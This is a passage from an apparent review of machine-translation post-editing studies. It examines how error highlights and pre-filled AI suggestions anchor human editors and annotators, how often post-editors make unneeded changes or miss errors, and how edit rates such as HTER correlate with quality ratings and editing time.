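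The paper's table also gives counts of 80, 125, 125 and 121 fixed errors, which don't match the percentages. Each condition had 32 planted errors (eight translators, two texts each, two errors per text), and the percentages correspond exactly to fixing 20, 29, 29 and 27 of them. Translators fixed about 79% of the planted errors in news texts and 83% in biomedical ones, which is also consistent with the 82% average across the four conditions.

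On these figures, highlights reduced missed errors from 12 to 3, a large difference, though it comes from only eight people. Highlights alone and highlights with suggestions differed by just two errors, which could easily be chance. Overall quality may have stayed flat because two errors in 200 words have little effect on an average score, and a single evaluator gave all the scores.

The software found only 11 of the 16 planted errors with one method and 10 with the other, so the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. The result therefore shows how much highlights can help when they cover every serious error. If translators fixed 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, highlights that covered 11 of the 16 would raise the overall rate to about 82%. The real figure could be lower if translators came to rely on the highlights and checked the rest of the text less carefully.

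Translators edited only about half of the highlighted spans, and three of the eight said the highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to find and delete the wrong ones.

The translators liked the suggestions better. Six thought the suggestions made them faster, although the logs recorded no average gain in speed, and seven said the suggestions influenced their edits. On average, the translators accepted 49% of the suggestions, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. This complicates the use of post-edits as human feedback, because an accepted suggestion is the language model's wording, which the translator only approved. It may be a good correction, but it doesn't show what the translator would have written without the suggestion.

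*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier, larger study with 42 professional translators. In the main part, 24 of them post-edited Italian or Dutch translations of the same English texts, with three translators per language in each of four conditions. One group saw no highlights, two saw different automatic highlights, and the last saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

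Highlights again helped translators fix planted errors, but the effect was smaller. Translators fixed 44% of the errors without highlights and 60–63% with highlights. One automatic method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but translators who saw its highlights fixed only 60%. Its highlights eliminated less than a third of the misses, compared with three-quarters for van Tellingen and colleagues' highlights. The planted errors may have been harder to recognise here, since several were wrong acronyms in specialist texts.

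The study also shows that highlights can change how much people edit. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while the share changed by Dutch translators fell from 14% to 9–11%.

To find out whether translators would have edited the highlighted words anyway, Sarti and colleagues compared the edits of the group that saw no highlights with where the highlights would have been. The table shows this comparison for the highlights based on earlier translators' edits. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

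| Share of text edited | Highlights visible | Highlights not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, inside highlights | 37% | 18% |
| Italian, outside highlights | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, inside highlights | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, outside highlights | 6% | 11% |

Dutch translators edited the highlighted text about as much as they would have without highlights, but changed roughly half as much of the rest. They may have made fewer unnecessary changes, or they may have taken the lack of a highlight as a sign that the text was fine. Italian translators edited more inside and outside the highlights. Perhaps the highlights made them more suspicious of the whole translation, but the three Italians who worked without highlights may also have been people who edit unusually little.

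Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the languages. With only three people per condition in each language, differences between individuals are at least as plausible an explanation, although the researchers' statistical model accounted for who the translator was.

HTER and correction rates from a tool with highlights aren't directly comparable with those from a tool without them, because the highlights could make the same draft look better or worse. Asking translators won't reliably reveal this effect, because most translators in the Sarti study said that highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors. Five of van Tellingen and colleagues' eight translators also felt that highlights made no difference to the errors they caught.

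### How pre-filled answers steer marks and labels

Post-editing starts from the machine's draft, and researchers call the draft's influence on the reviewer anchoring. Kreutzer and colleagues saw it in their data, where post-edits kept much of the machine's sentence structure and word choice. An interface can add another anchor by pre-filling the marks or labels that the annotator would otherwise supply.

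In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) added GPT-4's highlights of likely errors to ESA, and professional translators corrected the highlights before scoring each translation. The translators ended up with 1.63 errors per segment, close to GPT-4's original 1.51, while annotators working without highlights marked 0.45. Those given highlights also gave lower scores (76.7 against 81.8) and took only slightly less time (52 seconds against 58).

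The change in interface probably explains only part of this gap. The 0.45 figure comes from Kocmi and colleagues' first ESA run, which used bilingual speakers as annotators. When professional translators repeated that task without AI help, they marked 1.00 errors per segment. The most thorough MQM annotators had found 3.37 per segment in the same translations, so GPT-4's highlights may have helped annotators notice real errors that people working alone had missed.

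Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether annotators were accepting the highlights blindly. They planted nonsense in some translations and left it unhighlighted. Annotators with AI help marked it 71% of the time, and those without marked it 56% of the time. Those with AI help also became more sceptical after seeing such a failure, accepting 84% of the suggested marks in the document before it and 73% in the one after. They were clearly still reading the text, although nonsense is much easier to spot than a plausible mistranslation.

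Pre-filled marks also made annotators agree more. The correlation between two annotators' scores, calculated from their marks, rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Much of that increase is automatic, because people who start from the same marks and change only some of them will agree on the rest, even if those marks are wrong. The correlation between overall scores, which annotators had to give themselves, also rose, from 0.38 to 0.53.

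Another possible side effect of having GPT-4 supply the marks was that a GPT-4 translation system ranked first. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

A suggestion still influences an annotator who edits it. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to label events in ambiguous surveillance-style videos. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions for when events began and ended, what they were and whether they were normal. Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146.

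Annotators accepted only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged. They relabelled 50%, adjusted the start or end of 65%, and split or merged 57%, but deleted none. They may sometimes have merged segments instead of deleting them, though they also seem to have taken the model's list of events as given and worked on the details. The final start and end times differed from the model's by little more than a second on average.

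Agreement between annotators rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the change was in the start and end times of events, while the variety of labels stayed almost the same. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore think the suggestions mainly help with timing, but warn that the amount of editing doesn't rule out anchoring.

Suggestions had a much stronger effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment with 350 annotators. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form itself. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

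People who saw suggestions reported more confidence but took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those working alone. Part of the difference comes from an extra question they answered about how helpful the suggestions were.

The annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Their majority choices included 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81–87% with them, whether or not the interface mentioned AI. Presentation still made some difference. All five annotators agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted in the form, unanimously choosing 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% when they worked unaided.

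Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts. When shown GPT-4's list, they found it in 19, which made a rare reason for deciding about vaccination look common.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, which combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's own suggestions.

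The unaided labels may have been wrong, because people choosing from 20 themes can overlook some. A suggestion may remind them of one that does apply. Reminders and anchoring would both bring people's labels closer to the model's. Adding some plausible but wrong suggestions would help to tell the two effects apart, because annotators who were only using the list as a reminder should reject those.

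## Unneeded changes and missed errors in post-edited text

A developer who uses HTER or the correction rate as a quality score assumes that editors change all the wrong words and no others. Translation researchers have tested this assumption by checking post-edits change by change. Depending on the study, 16% to 38% of the changes were to text that was already correct, and the editors also missed real errors.

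### Checking each change

In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had three commercial systems translate English abstracts of language-technology papers into French. Sixteen researchers from that field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics then post-edited the drafts. The paper calls the group of four "Translators" for short, though it included students and professors. Everyone was instructed to make the text clear and acceptable for a French-language journal. In 24 cases both groups edited the same draft, and the study sorted every error and every change in these cases into five categories.

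| What happened to the text | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the draft, corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong in the draft, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong in the draft, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct in the draft, changed to another correct version | 99 | 49 |
| Correct in the draft, changed to something wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts made 417 changes, of which 132 (32%) were to text that was already correct, and 33 of those 132 made the text worse. The translators made 302 changes, of which 75 (25%) were to correct text, and 26 of those 75 made it worse. The translators also left 131 errors untouched, while the experts left 68.

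Unneeded changes and missed errors partly cancel out in a simple count of edits. The first three rows add up to about 355 errors in the drafts. Counting each change as one error would overestimate that number by 18% for the experts and underestimate it by 16% for the translators. Both totals are fairly close to the true number, even though only 285 of the experts' changes and 227 of the translators' were to text that contained an error.

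The experts' heavier editing also produced better texts. On a 100-point scale that deducts points for errors by severity, the drafts averaged 62, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87. A low HTER can therefore mean that the editor missed errors. Across all 337 post-edited abstracts, where the two groups mostly worked on different texts, average HTER for the three systems ranged from 7% to 11% for translators and from 14% to 24% for experts.

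Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have changed less because they followed the professional norm of making only necessary changes, or because they lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was wrong. The categories support both explanations. Restraint can explain why the translators made fewer changes to correct text, but not why they left twice as many errors, since correcting an error is always necessary.

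The experts also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers. An author knows which term is right and what each sentence was supposed to mean. The experts' versions contained 1.6 terminology errors per text, compared with 2.6 in the translators' versions. But omissions were the experts' third most common error and were not among the translators' ten most common. Some authors may have revised their abstract as they edited, and an annotator comparing it with the English would count anything they cut as an omission. An expert checking someone else's work would probably find fewer errors, and might also rewrite less.

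With only four translators and 24 drafts, a single person could affect these results considerably. For example, all the critical errors in the post-edits came from one text by one translator.

### Whether instructions reduce preferential edits

In a 2013 study, Giselle de Almeida called a change "preferential" if the sentence would have been accurate and grammatical without it. She classed 16% to 25% of changes as preferential, depending on the language pair. The post-editors in her study also failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced new errors in about 5%. Jean Nitzke and Anne-Kathrin Gros call preferential changes "over-editing" in their chapter of *Translation Revision and Post-editing*.

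Post-editors can still make unneeded changes when told to edit lightly. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) studied five translation students who post-edited a short English news-site text in Finnish. The students had discussed light post-editing in class and were instructed to use as much of the machine's text as possible, changing sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. The abstract reports that 34% of their edits were unnecessary. A later paper on a larger set of students, *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019), refers to the 2017 study as a pilot and gives the figure as 38%. It also reports that 9% of the edits were incorrect and that the students missed a necessary change in 3% of the words they left alone.

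Many of the students' unnecessary edits changed the word order, which is fairly free in Finnish, or deleted personal pronouns that the sentence could have kept. A developer could therefore give less weight to some types of edit for a given language instead of treating all edits as equally doubtful.

The pilot had no group with looser instructions, so it can't show how much the light-editing rules helped. Students told to edit lightly made a slightly larger share of unneeded changes than the people preparing text for a journal in the study by Minder and colleagues, but the two studies differed in their languages, drafts and definitions of "correct". Koponen and Salmi also describe an earlier study by Marian Flanagan and Tina Paulsen Christensen, in which three trainees understood the rules on grammar and meaning but each read the rules on style differently. The trainees later said they had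 spent a lot of time on unneeded stylistic changes.

People also disagree about whether a text needs editing at all. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language-understanding tests in Slovak, a native speaker picked out 30 machine-translated items as needing post-editing and 30 as not needing it. Other annotators who judged the same 60 items agreed that 14 of the first 30 needed work but considered the other 16 accurate. They found one fault in the second group, a sentence without a capital letter. Their edits nearly always improved the text, though one annotator accidentally repeated a word.

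Instructions probably work better when editors can see whether they are following them. Snover and colleagues showed their editors a running count of edits, which gives constant feedback that a written rule doesn't. For anyone who uses post-edits to evaluate a system, Koponen and colleagues also recommend having several people edit the same text and checking their corrections.

### How often people leave output alone

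If post-editors changed only errors, the share of sentences they left untouched would be a simple measure of quality. In practice, that share ranges from 0.29% in the 2020 comparison of marking and post-editing to more than 70% in some professional studies.

Two of the figures in the table come from public datasets used in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024). Three come from *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), a study with ten in-house translators at an insurance company. The last two are for Google Translate drafts and come from *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), in which 18 professionals post-edited translations of the same English texts into six languages.

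| Source | Languages | Material | Left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | English–German | Wikipedia | 448 of 7,000 (6.4%) |
| Berger and colleagues | English–Russian | Microsoft Office text | 5,263 of 9,290 (56.7%) |
| Fischer and Läubli | German–English | Insurance documents | 113 of 150 (75%) |
| Fischer and Läubli | German–French | Insurance documents | 148 of 238 (62%) |
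| Fischer and Läubli | German–Italian | Insurance documents | 198 of 248 (80%) |
| DivEMT | English–Dutch and English–Italian | Wikimedia texts | about 25% |
| DivEMT | English–Ukrainian and English–Vietnamese | Wikimedia texts | about 3% |

Differences in output quality must explain some of this. Microsoft's own production system translated the Office text, and Fischer and Läubli trained their systems partly on the insurance company's past translations and terminology. Translations from a system suited to the material should need less correction.

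But quality may not explain a gap as large as the one between the German and Russian datasets. Berger and colleagues scored the drafts in the test portions with XCOMET-XL, a model that can estimate translation quality without a human reference. The German drafts averaged 92.8 and the Russian ones 93.1. A larger version of the model rated the German drafts slightly higher, at 94.5 against 91.4. The scores may not be fully comparable across languages, and they cover the test portions, while the figures for untouched text come from the training portions. Even so, the scores give no reason to think the German drafts needed editing nine times out of ten if the Russian ones needed it less than half the time.

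Instructions and time limits are another likely cause of the difference. In their insurance study, Fischer and Läubli told translators to correct spelling and grammar but leave style alone, and gave them 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds each. Three of the ten ran out of time. The DivEMT translators had ample time and were aiming for publishable quality. The time limit and the instruction to leave style alone would both increase the share of text left unchanged, whatever its quality.

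Fischer and Läubli's design also shows how much people edit when a professional wrote the draft. Half of the segments were human translations, but the researchers told the translators that the whole text came from a machine. The translators still edited 13% of the human segments in English, 28% in French and 27% in Italian. In Italian they edited the human translations more often than the machine's (20%), though that difference could be due to chance. Some of these edits corrected real errors, and others fixed inconsistencies caused by mixing the two translations, such as different French terms for "sole proprietorship". A machine translation as good as a professional's would probably have prompted a similar number of edits, so a developer shouldn't expect the rate to fall to zero.

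Pay could matter too, but none of these studies varied it. DivEMT paid translators their usual rates and counted every word as new, and the 2020 comparison paid a flat fee, so nobody in either study earned more by changing more. Money doesn't seem to have driven the heavy editing in either case, though it might in a workplace that pays by the number of edits.

Text length also affects the share of texts left unedited. Minder's post-editors left only 13 of 337 texts unedited, but each text was a whole abstract with its title. If an editor independently leaves each sentence alone 75% of the time, they will leave only 13% of seven-sentence abstracts unchanged. Editors will likewise rarely leave a language model's response of several paragraphs unchanged, even if most of its sentences are fine. The share of sentences left alone would be more informative than the share of whole responses.

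### Differences between individual translators

DivEMT controls for more of these factors than the other studies. The translators all worked from the same English texts with the same guidelines and editing tool, and none of them knew that the drafts came from two different systems. They accepted fewer sentences from the weaker system, the open model mBART-50, which suggests that they were responding to quality.

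Translators also varied widely in how many sentences they accepted. One Dutch and one Italian translator edited similarly even though they had post-edited different sets of sentences, and Sarti and colleagues attribute this to personal preference. Each language had only three translators, so a language's average depends heavily on who they were. The gap between 25% for Dutch and 3% for Vietnamese may be partly because the three Vietnamese translators were strict. Google Translate is also likely to be weaker in some languages than others, but the study's automatic scores can't confirm this because they aren't comparable across languages.

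Sarti and colleagues call the untouched sentences "errorless". Their data don't fully support this, since they didn't assess the quality of the finished translations. An untouched sentence might contain no errors, an error the translator missed, or an error the translator noticed but considered too small to fix. In the study by Minder and colleagues, experts preparing text for publication left 19% of the draft's errors unchanged, and translators left 37%.

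### Errors inherited from the draft

Post-editors miss some errors because the draft reads well. In the 2020 study, one English sentence mentions "a software called cadnano". The translation system changed the name to "Caboano", and the error was still there after post-editing. The participants could have caught it by checking the name against the English sentence on their screen.

Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a message changes as people whisper it down a line. They say it happens when a mistranslation doesn't make the sentence less fluent and more obvious problems elsewhere in it need correcting. A made-up name looks like any other unfamiliar name, so nothing in the German prompts the editor to check it.

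In their other example, the post-editor made heavy changes but kept the machine's error. The English is "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", which the existing human translation reads as the chemistry of today's oceans. The machine attached "today" to the verb and wrote "Ich betrachte heute die Chemie des Ozeans", meaning that the speaker is looking at it today. The post-editor changed this to "Ich erforsche täglich die Chemie der Meere", or "I research the chemistry of the seas daily". This replaced four of the seven words, for an HTER of 0.57, but the adverb still modified the verb. A developer would conclude that "heute" was a poor word choice, when the error was attaching it to the verb instead of the ocean.

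The sentence is ambiguous on its own, so the editor may have lacked context, but that doesn't explain "Caboano". Two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens. The experiments with planted critical errors give a better idea, and professionals working without highlights missed many errors there too.

A post-edited text can have no countable errors and still read like a machine translation because the editor never reconsidered its style. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited texts with translations that people wrote from scratch, using three datasets and five translation directions. The post-edited texts had more of the traits that tend to distinguish translations from other writing, such as simpler language and structures carried over from the source. Earlier studies had found post-edited texts as good as human translations or better, but Toral points out that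 most of them measured quality only by counting errors.

### How draft quality changes what people fix

Language-model drafts raise the same problems. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) examines audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. Thirty beginners each described five videos of about two minutes, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Two of the drafts came from a model told only to "describe the scene", and the other two from a system that followed professional guidelines and took account of the dialogue and earlier scenes.

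| Per video | Unguided draft | Guided draft |
|---|---|---|
| Passages deleted | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Passages reworded | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Passages added | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Average time | about 31 minutes | about 14 minutes |

The amount of editing clearly reflected the quality of the draft, but mostly because the unguided drafts were so repetitive. Of the 664 passages people deleted from those drafts, 549 repeated a nearby passage and only 19 contained something untrue. One neuroscience video accounted for 423 of the deletions. A developer who counted deletions as errors would have learned little about the drafts' accuracy.

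Correcting the drafts may have distracted people from what was missing. Both drafts for a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 people who wrote their descriptions from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight who edited the guided draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the unguided draft did. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the cadnano example, in which obvious problems seem to have drawn attention away from a less visible one.

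Editors also missed subtle errors in the guided drafts, even though these drafts were better. In the guided draft for an origami video, the instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for the neuroscience video gave the wrong location for a circle in a neuron, and two of 15 editors changed the description. No editor deleted anything from the guided drafts for being untrue. Editors may have trusted these drafts more because they were good, but the study can't confirm this because the same subtle errors weren't put into the unguided drafts.

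The draft's wording also influenced what people added. The unguided draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* left out an action, so one editor added "The woman is hiding behind the clothes hanger". The woman is Rapunzel, the main character, but the editor called her "the woman", as the draft had.

Some edits introduced information that the editors couldn't check. The draft for the cooking video mentioned "chili sauce", which the system had taken from the video's YouTube description. Editors couldn't see that description, and the video showed only a red sauce. One person changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup". Other recorded edits weren't deliberate. When someone changed the text, the editing tool automatically set the video to pause for the narration, and people didn't always switch this back. According to Do and colleagues, this default caused most of the playback changes that had no apparent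 purpose.

### Are stylistic edits noise?

Researchers who count errors have good reason to treat preferential changes as noise, but "unnecessary" often means only that the draft was already accurate and grammatical. In the Finnish pilot, the machine translated the English word "output" as "production" in one sentence and "publication" in another. Because the students were doing light editing, Koponen and Salmi decided that making the two consistent would count as unnecessary if both were acceptable in meaning. An editor preparing the text for publication would probably call it a correction.

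In a similar example from the audio-description study, an editor changed the beginning of "Oil is added to the mixture, continue to mix till fully incorporated" to "Add 1/2 tbs oil to the mixture". The original was understandable and true, but the new version gives the amount and addresses the viewer directly, as a recipe should. Professional guidelines for audio description also favour active language. An error count might include the missing quantity, but it would not reflect the improvement in voice.

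Berger and colleagues argue for treating post-edits as preferences. People can find it hard to choose consistently between two finished translations when one is more fluent and the other more faithful. A post-editor instead revises a single draft to improve it, so the edited version is preferred "by construction", and a developer can learn from it whether or not the draft contained an error.

This argument shows what the editor intended, but the edit may not have improved the text. In the study by Minder and colleagues, a quarter of the experts' changes to correct text introduced an error. The rest replaced one correct version with another, and the categories don't record whether the new version was better. An edit may also reflect only one person's preference. Some of the beginners added characters' feelings to their audio descriptions, such as "afraid that he may wake up at any moment".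 Traditional guidelines discourage this kind of interpretation, but some recent research suggests that it can help the audience, so two competent editors could make opposite changes.

How much style matters also depends on the kind of text. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) examined post-edits of translations into Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Based on a language model's classification of 200 examples, 49.5% of the post-edits to literary texts were purely stylistic. A smaller manual check of the news post-edits found mostly punctuation and spelling fixes. Discarding stylistic edits would remove little of the news data but about half of the literary data, where a reader might well consider style the main measure of quality.

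Edina Robin's 2018 scheme for classifying revisions, which Koponen and colleagues describe, is one way to separate these cases. In this scheme, changes that correct the meaning or grammar are compulsory. Changes that follow the conventions of a type of text, or make it communicate better, are optional, and changes that reflect only the reviser's taste are "pointless". It can be hard to tell from a single edit whether someone was following a convention or their own taste. If several people edit the same draft independently and most of them turn a passive recipe step into an instruction, a shared convention is more likely than personal taste. Readers who don't know which version is the draft could then say which they prefer.

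## Whether judgements and edits give the same quality scores

Post-edits include unneeded changes and leave some errors in place, so a score based on them may not match people's judgements of the same text. Several studies have collected both. Outputs that people rate poorly tend to need more editing, but one score only weakly predicts the other for an individual sentence. Most of these studies used rating scales rather than acceptance judgements, and the most detailed ones predate today's language models.

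### Ratings and post-edits of the same translations

The most thorough comparison is by Bentivogli and colleagues (2018). Nine neural systems translated 603 TED talk sentences from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Nine professional translators post-edited the outputs. The nine outputs for each sentence went to nine different translators, and each translator received an equal number of outputs from each system.

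Linguists also rated every output from 0 to 100. In one set of ratings, they compared the output with the source sentence, and in the other, with an independent human translation. Each output received at least two ratings of each kind. To make strict and lenient raters comparable, the researchers expressed each score as its distance from that rater's average.

The table shows how the ratings correlated with three edit rates, averaged over the nine systems. The correlations are negative because a good translation should have a high rating and a low edit rate.

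| Text used to calculate the edit rate | Dutch–German, rated against source | Romanian–Italian, rated against source | Dutch–German, rated against human translation | Romanian–Italian, rated against human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of the nine post-edits | −0.55 | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| The output's own post-edit (HTER) | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.41 | −0.39 |
| Independent human translation | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

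HTER and the source-based ratings shared only 23% of their variation in Dutch–German and 19% in Romanian–Italian, calculated by squaring their correlation. Bentivogli and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation between ratings and post-edits as good. They also plot the sentences of one Romanian–Italian system, for which the ratings and the distance to the closest post-edit had a stronger correlation (−0.58) but still shared only about a third of their variation.

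The bottom row shows that ratings also depend on what the rater sees. When raters saw the human translation, their scores followed the output's distance from that translation more closely. The raters seem to have penalised some outputs for using different words from the translation.

### Why the two scores conflict

Bentivogli and colleagues inspected a sample of sentences on which the ratings and edit rates disagreed. In some, the translation had a poor rating but needed little editing. One Romanian sentence said an aircraft had no flaps, hinges or ailerons, but the Italian output said it had no flowers, balconies or lists. The translator replaced the three nouns, for an edit rate of 14%, but the rating was 28 out of 100. The researchers consider both scores correct, since the output would mislead a reader but saved the translator work.

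Other translations had good ratings but needed heavy editing. In one, the female friends in "my friends, committed feminists, were aghast" became male. Italian marks gender on several words, so the translator changed five of them but missed the masculine ending on "rimasti". The edit rate was 48%, but the rating was 88 because the sentence was easy to understand. Some very short or very long sentences had high edit rates because the software split the text into words incorrectly and counted edits that weren't real.

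Unneeded rewriting isn't among these causes, probably because the researchers chose the examples using the distance to the closest of nine post-edits, which removes much of the effect of one translator's preferences. With ordinary HTER, unneeded rewriting would be another common reason for a well-rated sentence to have a high edit rate.

Some developers try to correct for severity by giving certain edits more weight. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, turned post-edits into quality scores for training a model that rates translations. They scored each draft by its overlap with the post-edit, and subtracted 20 points if the reviewer had corrected a number, a web address or an item that should have stayed untranslated. The deduction works for errors that software can recognise by their form, but it wouldn't apply to "flowers" in place of "flaps".

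### Scoring against the closest post-edit

After calculating HTER, Bentivogli and colleagues also compared each output with the other eight post-edits of the same sentence and kept the lowest of the nine edit rates. For a third of the sentences, another system's post-edit was closer to the output than its own. For another third, the output's own post-edit tied with at least one other as the closest, and for the remaining third it was the single closest.

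Measuring edits against the closest available text instead of the translators' own post-edits reduced the average edit rate across all sentences and systems from 29.96% to 23.80% for Dutch–German and from 31.25% to 23.64% for Romanian–Italian. The translators' post-edits therefore contained about 6 and 8 more edits per 100 words than the closest text, or 21% and 24% of all their edits. In 2013, de Almeida classed a similar share of changes, 16–25%, as preferential.

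Some of these edits may have been necessary. If two systems made the same mistake and one translator missed it, that translator's text would be closer to both outputs. Choosing the lowest of nine edit rates favours such texts. A translator also has to keep a talk consistent, for example by using the same form of "you" throughout, so a change that looks unnecessary in one sentence may be needed to match another.

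On the other hand, nine post-edits can't include every acceptable translation. The other eight translators were correcting different drafts and had no reason to keep this one's wording. It took seven of their texts in Dutch–German, and six in Romanian–Italian, before the closest was as near to the output as its own post-edit. A second translator who corrected the same output with as few changes as possible would probably have come closer. The figures of 21% and 24% are therefore rough estimates of avoidable editing, and the true share could be higher or lower.

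The correlations give some support to the idea that the extra edits had little to do with quality. Removing those edits strengthened the correlation with source-based ratings from −0.48 to −0.55 in one language pair and from −0.43 to −0.53 in the other. However, taking the best of nine texts also reduces all kinds of random variation, including the effect of one translator doing unusually poor work.

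Few developers could pay for nine post-edits of every sentence, but a company that has kept post-edits of older versions of its system can reuse them to score a new one. Post-edits of other systems' outputs are far better references than an independent translation, which was never the closest text to the output being scored and gave edit rates above 60%.

### Which score predicts the work involved

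In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) objected to judging edit rates by how well they match ratings. They argued that a company that wants translations that are quick to correct should compare both scores with correction time. An unneeded edit still takes time, so the distance to the closest post-edit could be a better measure of quality but a worse one of work. They left that comparison for later research.

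They did compare ordinary HTER with ratings. Five professional translators each post-edited the same 1,047 English–Spanish segments, which 41 systems had produced for competitions between 2008 and 2012. Crowd workers had already rated the segments. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the segments matched their ranking by post-editing time per word, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranges cover the five translators.

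| Score | Match with the same translator's time | Match with the other four translators' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd rating | 0.38–0.48 | 0.51–0.61 |
| HTER | 0.58–0.71 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Keystrokes per character | 0.63–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Measured time | 1 | 0.58–0.63 |

HTER was clearly better than ratings at predicting how long the person who made the edits took. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used one translator's edits to predict the others' times. HTER then averaged 0.57 and ratings 0.53, and ratings did better for two of the five translators. When a translator rewrites a sentence to suit their own taste, both their editing time and their HTER go up, but this does little to predict how long a colleague would need.

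Scarton and colleagues recommend measures based on actual post-editing wherever they are available. This is sound advice for measuring work already done, but their results suggest that an average of many ratings predicts someone else's work nearly as well as one person's edits do. Anyone who can read both languages can supply a rating.

Edit-based scores also had a larger advantage among the 500 segments that were quickest to correct than among the 500 slowest. Scarton and colleagues suggest that when translations are very bad, how much of the meaning they preserve also determines how long they take to fix. If so, ratings and edits should diverge more as systems improve.

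### How reliable the judgements are

Two scores can't correlate strongly if either is noisy, and individual ratings are very noisy. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students judge German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better translation or said they had no preference.

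| Type of judgement | Alpha between annotators | Alpha for one annotator's repeats (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point rating, adjusted for each person's average and spread | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choice between two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The students found choosing between two translations slightly easier than scoring one, as people often assume. Their choices were also somewhat more consistent on repeats than the scores were, though that difference could be due to chance. The students agreed with each other no more than the raters did. Choices were hardest when the two translations were similar or equally bad. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error, and to score long sentences with only a few serious mistakes.

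When the researchers dropped the people who had contradicted themselves most, agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight remaining raters and to 0.39 among the five remaining students in the other group. These figures overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results and discarded at least half of the annotators. Adjusting for strictness discards no annotators, but it requires ratings on a scale, and there was no equivalent correction for the pairwise choices.

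The ratings are about as unreliable as the 2020 study's markings, which had an alpha of 0.20. That study's post-edits had a higher alpha, but only for how much of each sentence people changed.

Measuring the similarity of the finished texts can overstate agreement even more. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) reports that two annotators' post-edits of the same 100 items were 88% similar, and treats this as a sign of high consistency. But both annotators started from the same drafts, so if each had changed 6% of the text in completely different places, the results would still have been about 88% similar.

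A standard formula shows how much noise in the ratings can matter. If single ratings have a reliability of ρ, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the average's expected correlation with any other score is at most the square root of that number. With ρ = 0.28, as in the students' adjusted ratings, two ratings per sentence give a maximum correlation of about 0.66, while 22 ratings give 0.95. The linguists in the 2018 comparison probably agreed more than the students did. Even so, noise could explain a good part of the distance between their −0.48 and a perfect −1.

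Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) averaged 15 to 80 ratings per translation in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* and found higher correlations with HTER. In absolute value, these ranged from 0.54 for English–German to 0.78 for German–English across nine language pairs. Less noise is one possible reason. Another is that the post-editors and raters both worked from the same human translation, without the source, so its wording could have influenced both scores in the same way. The instruction to post-editors to change as little as possible may also have contributed. Some language pairs had only 70 translations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

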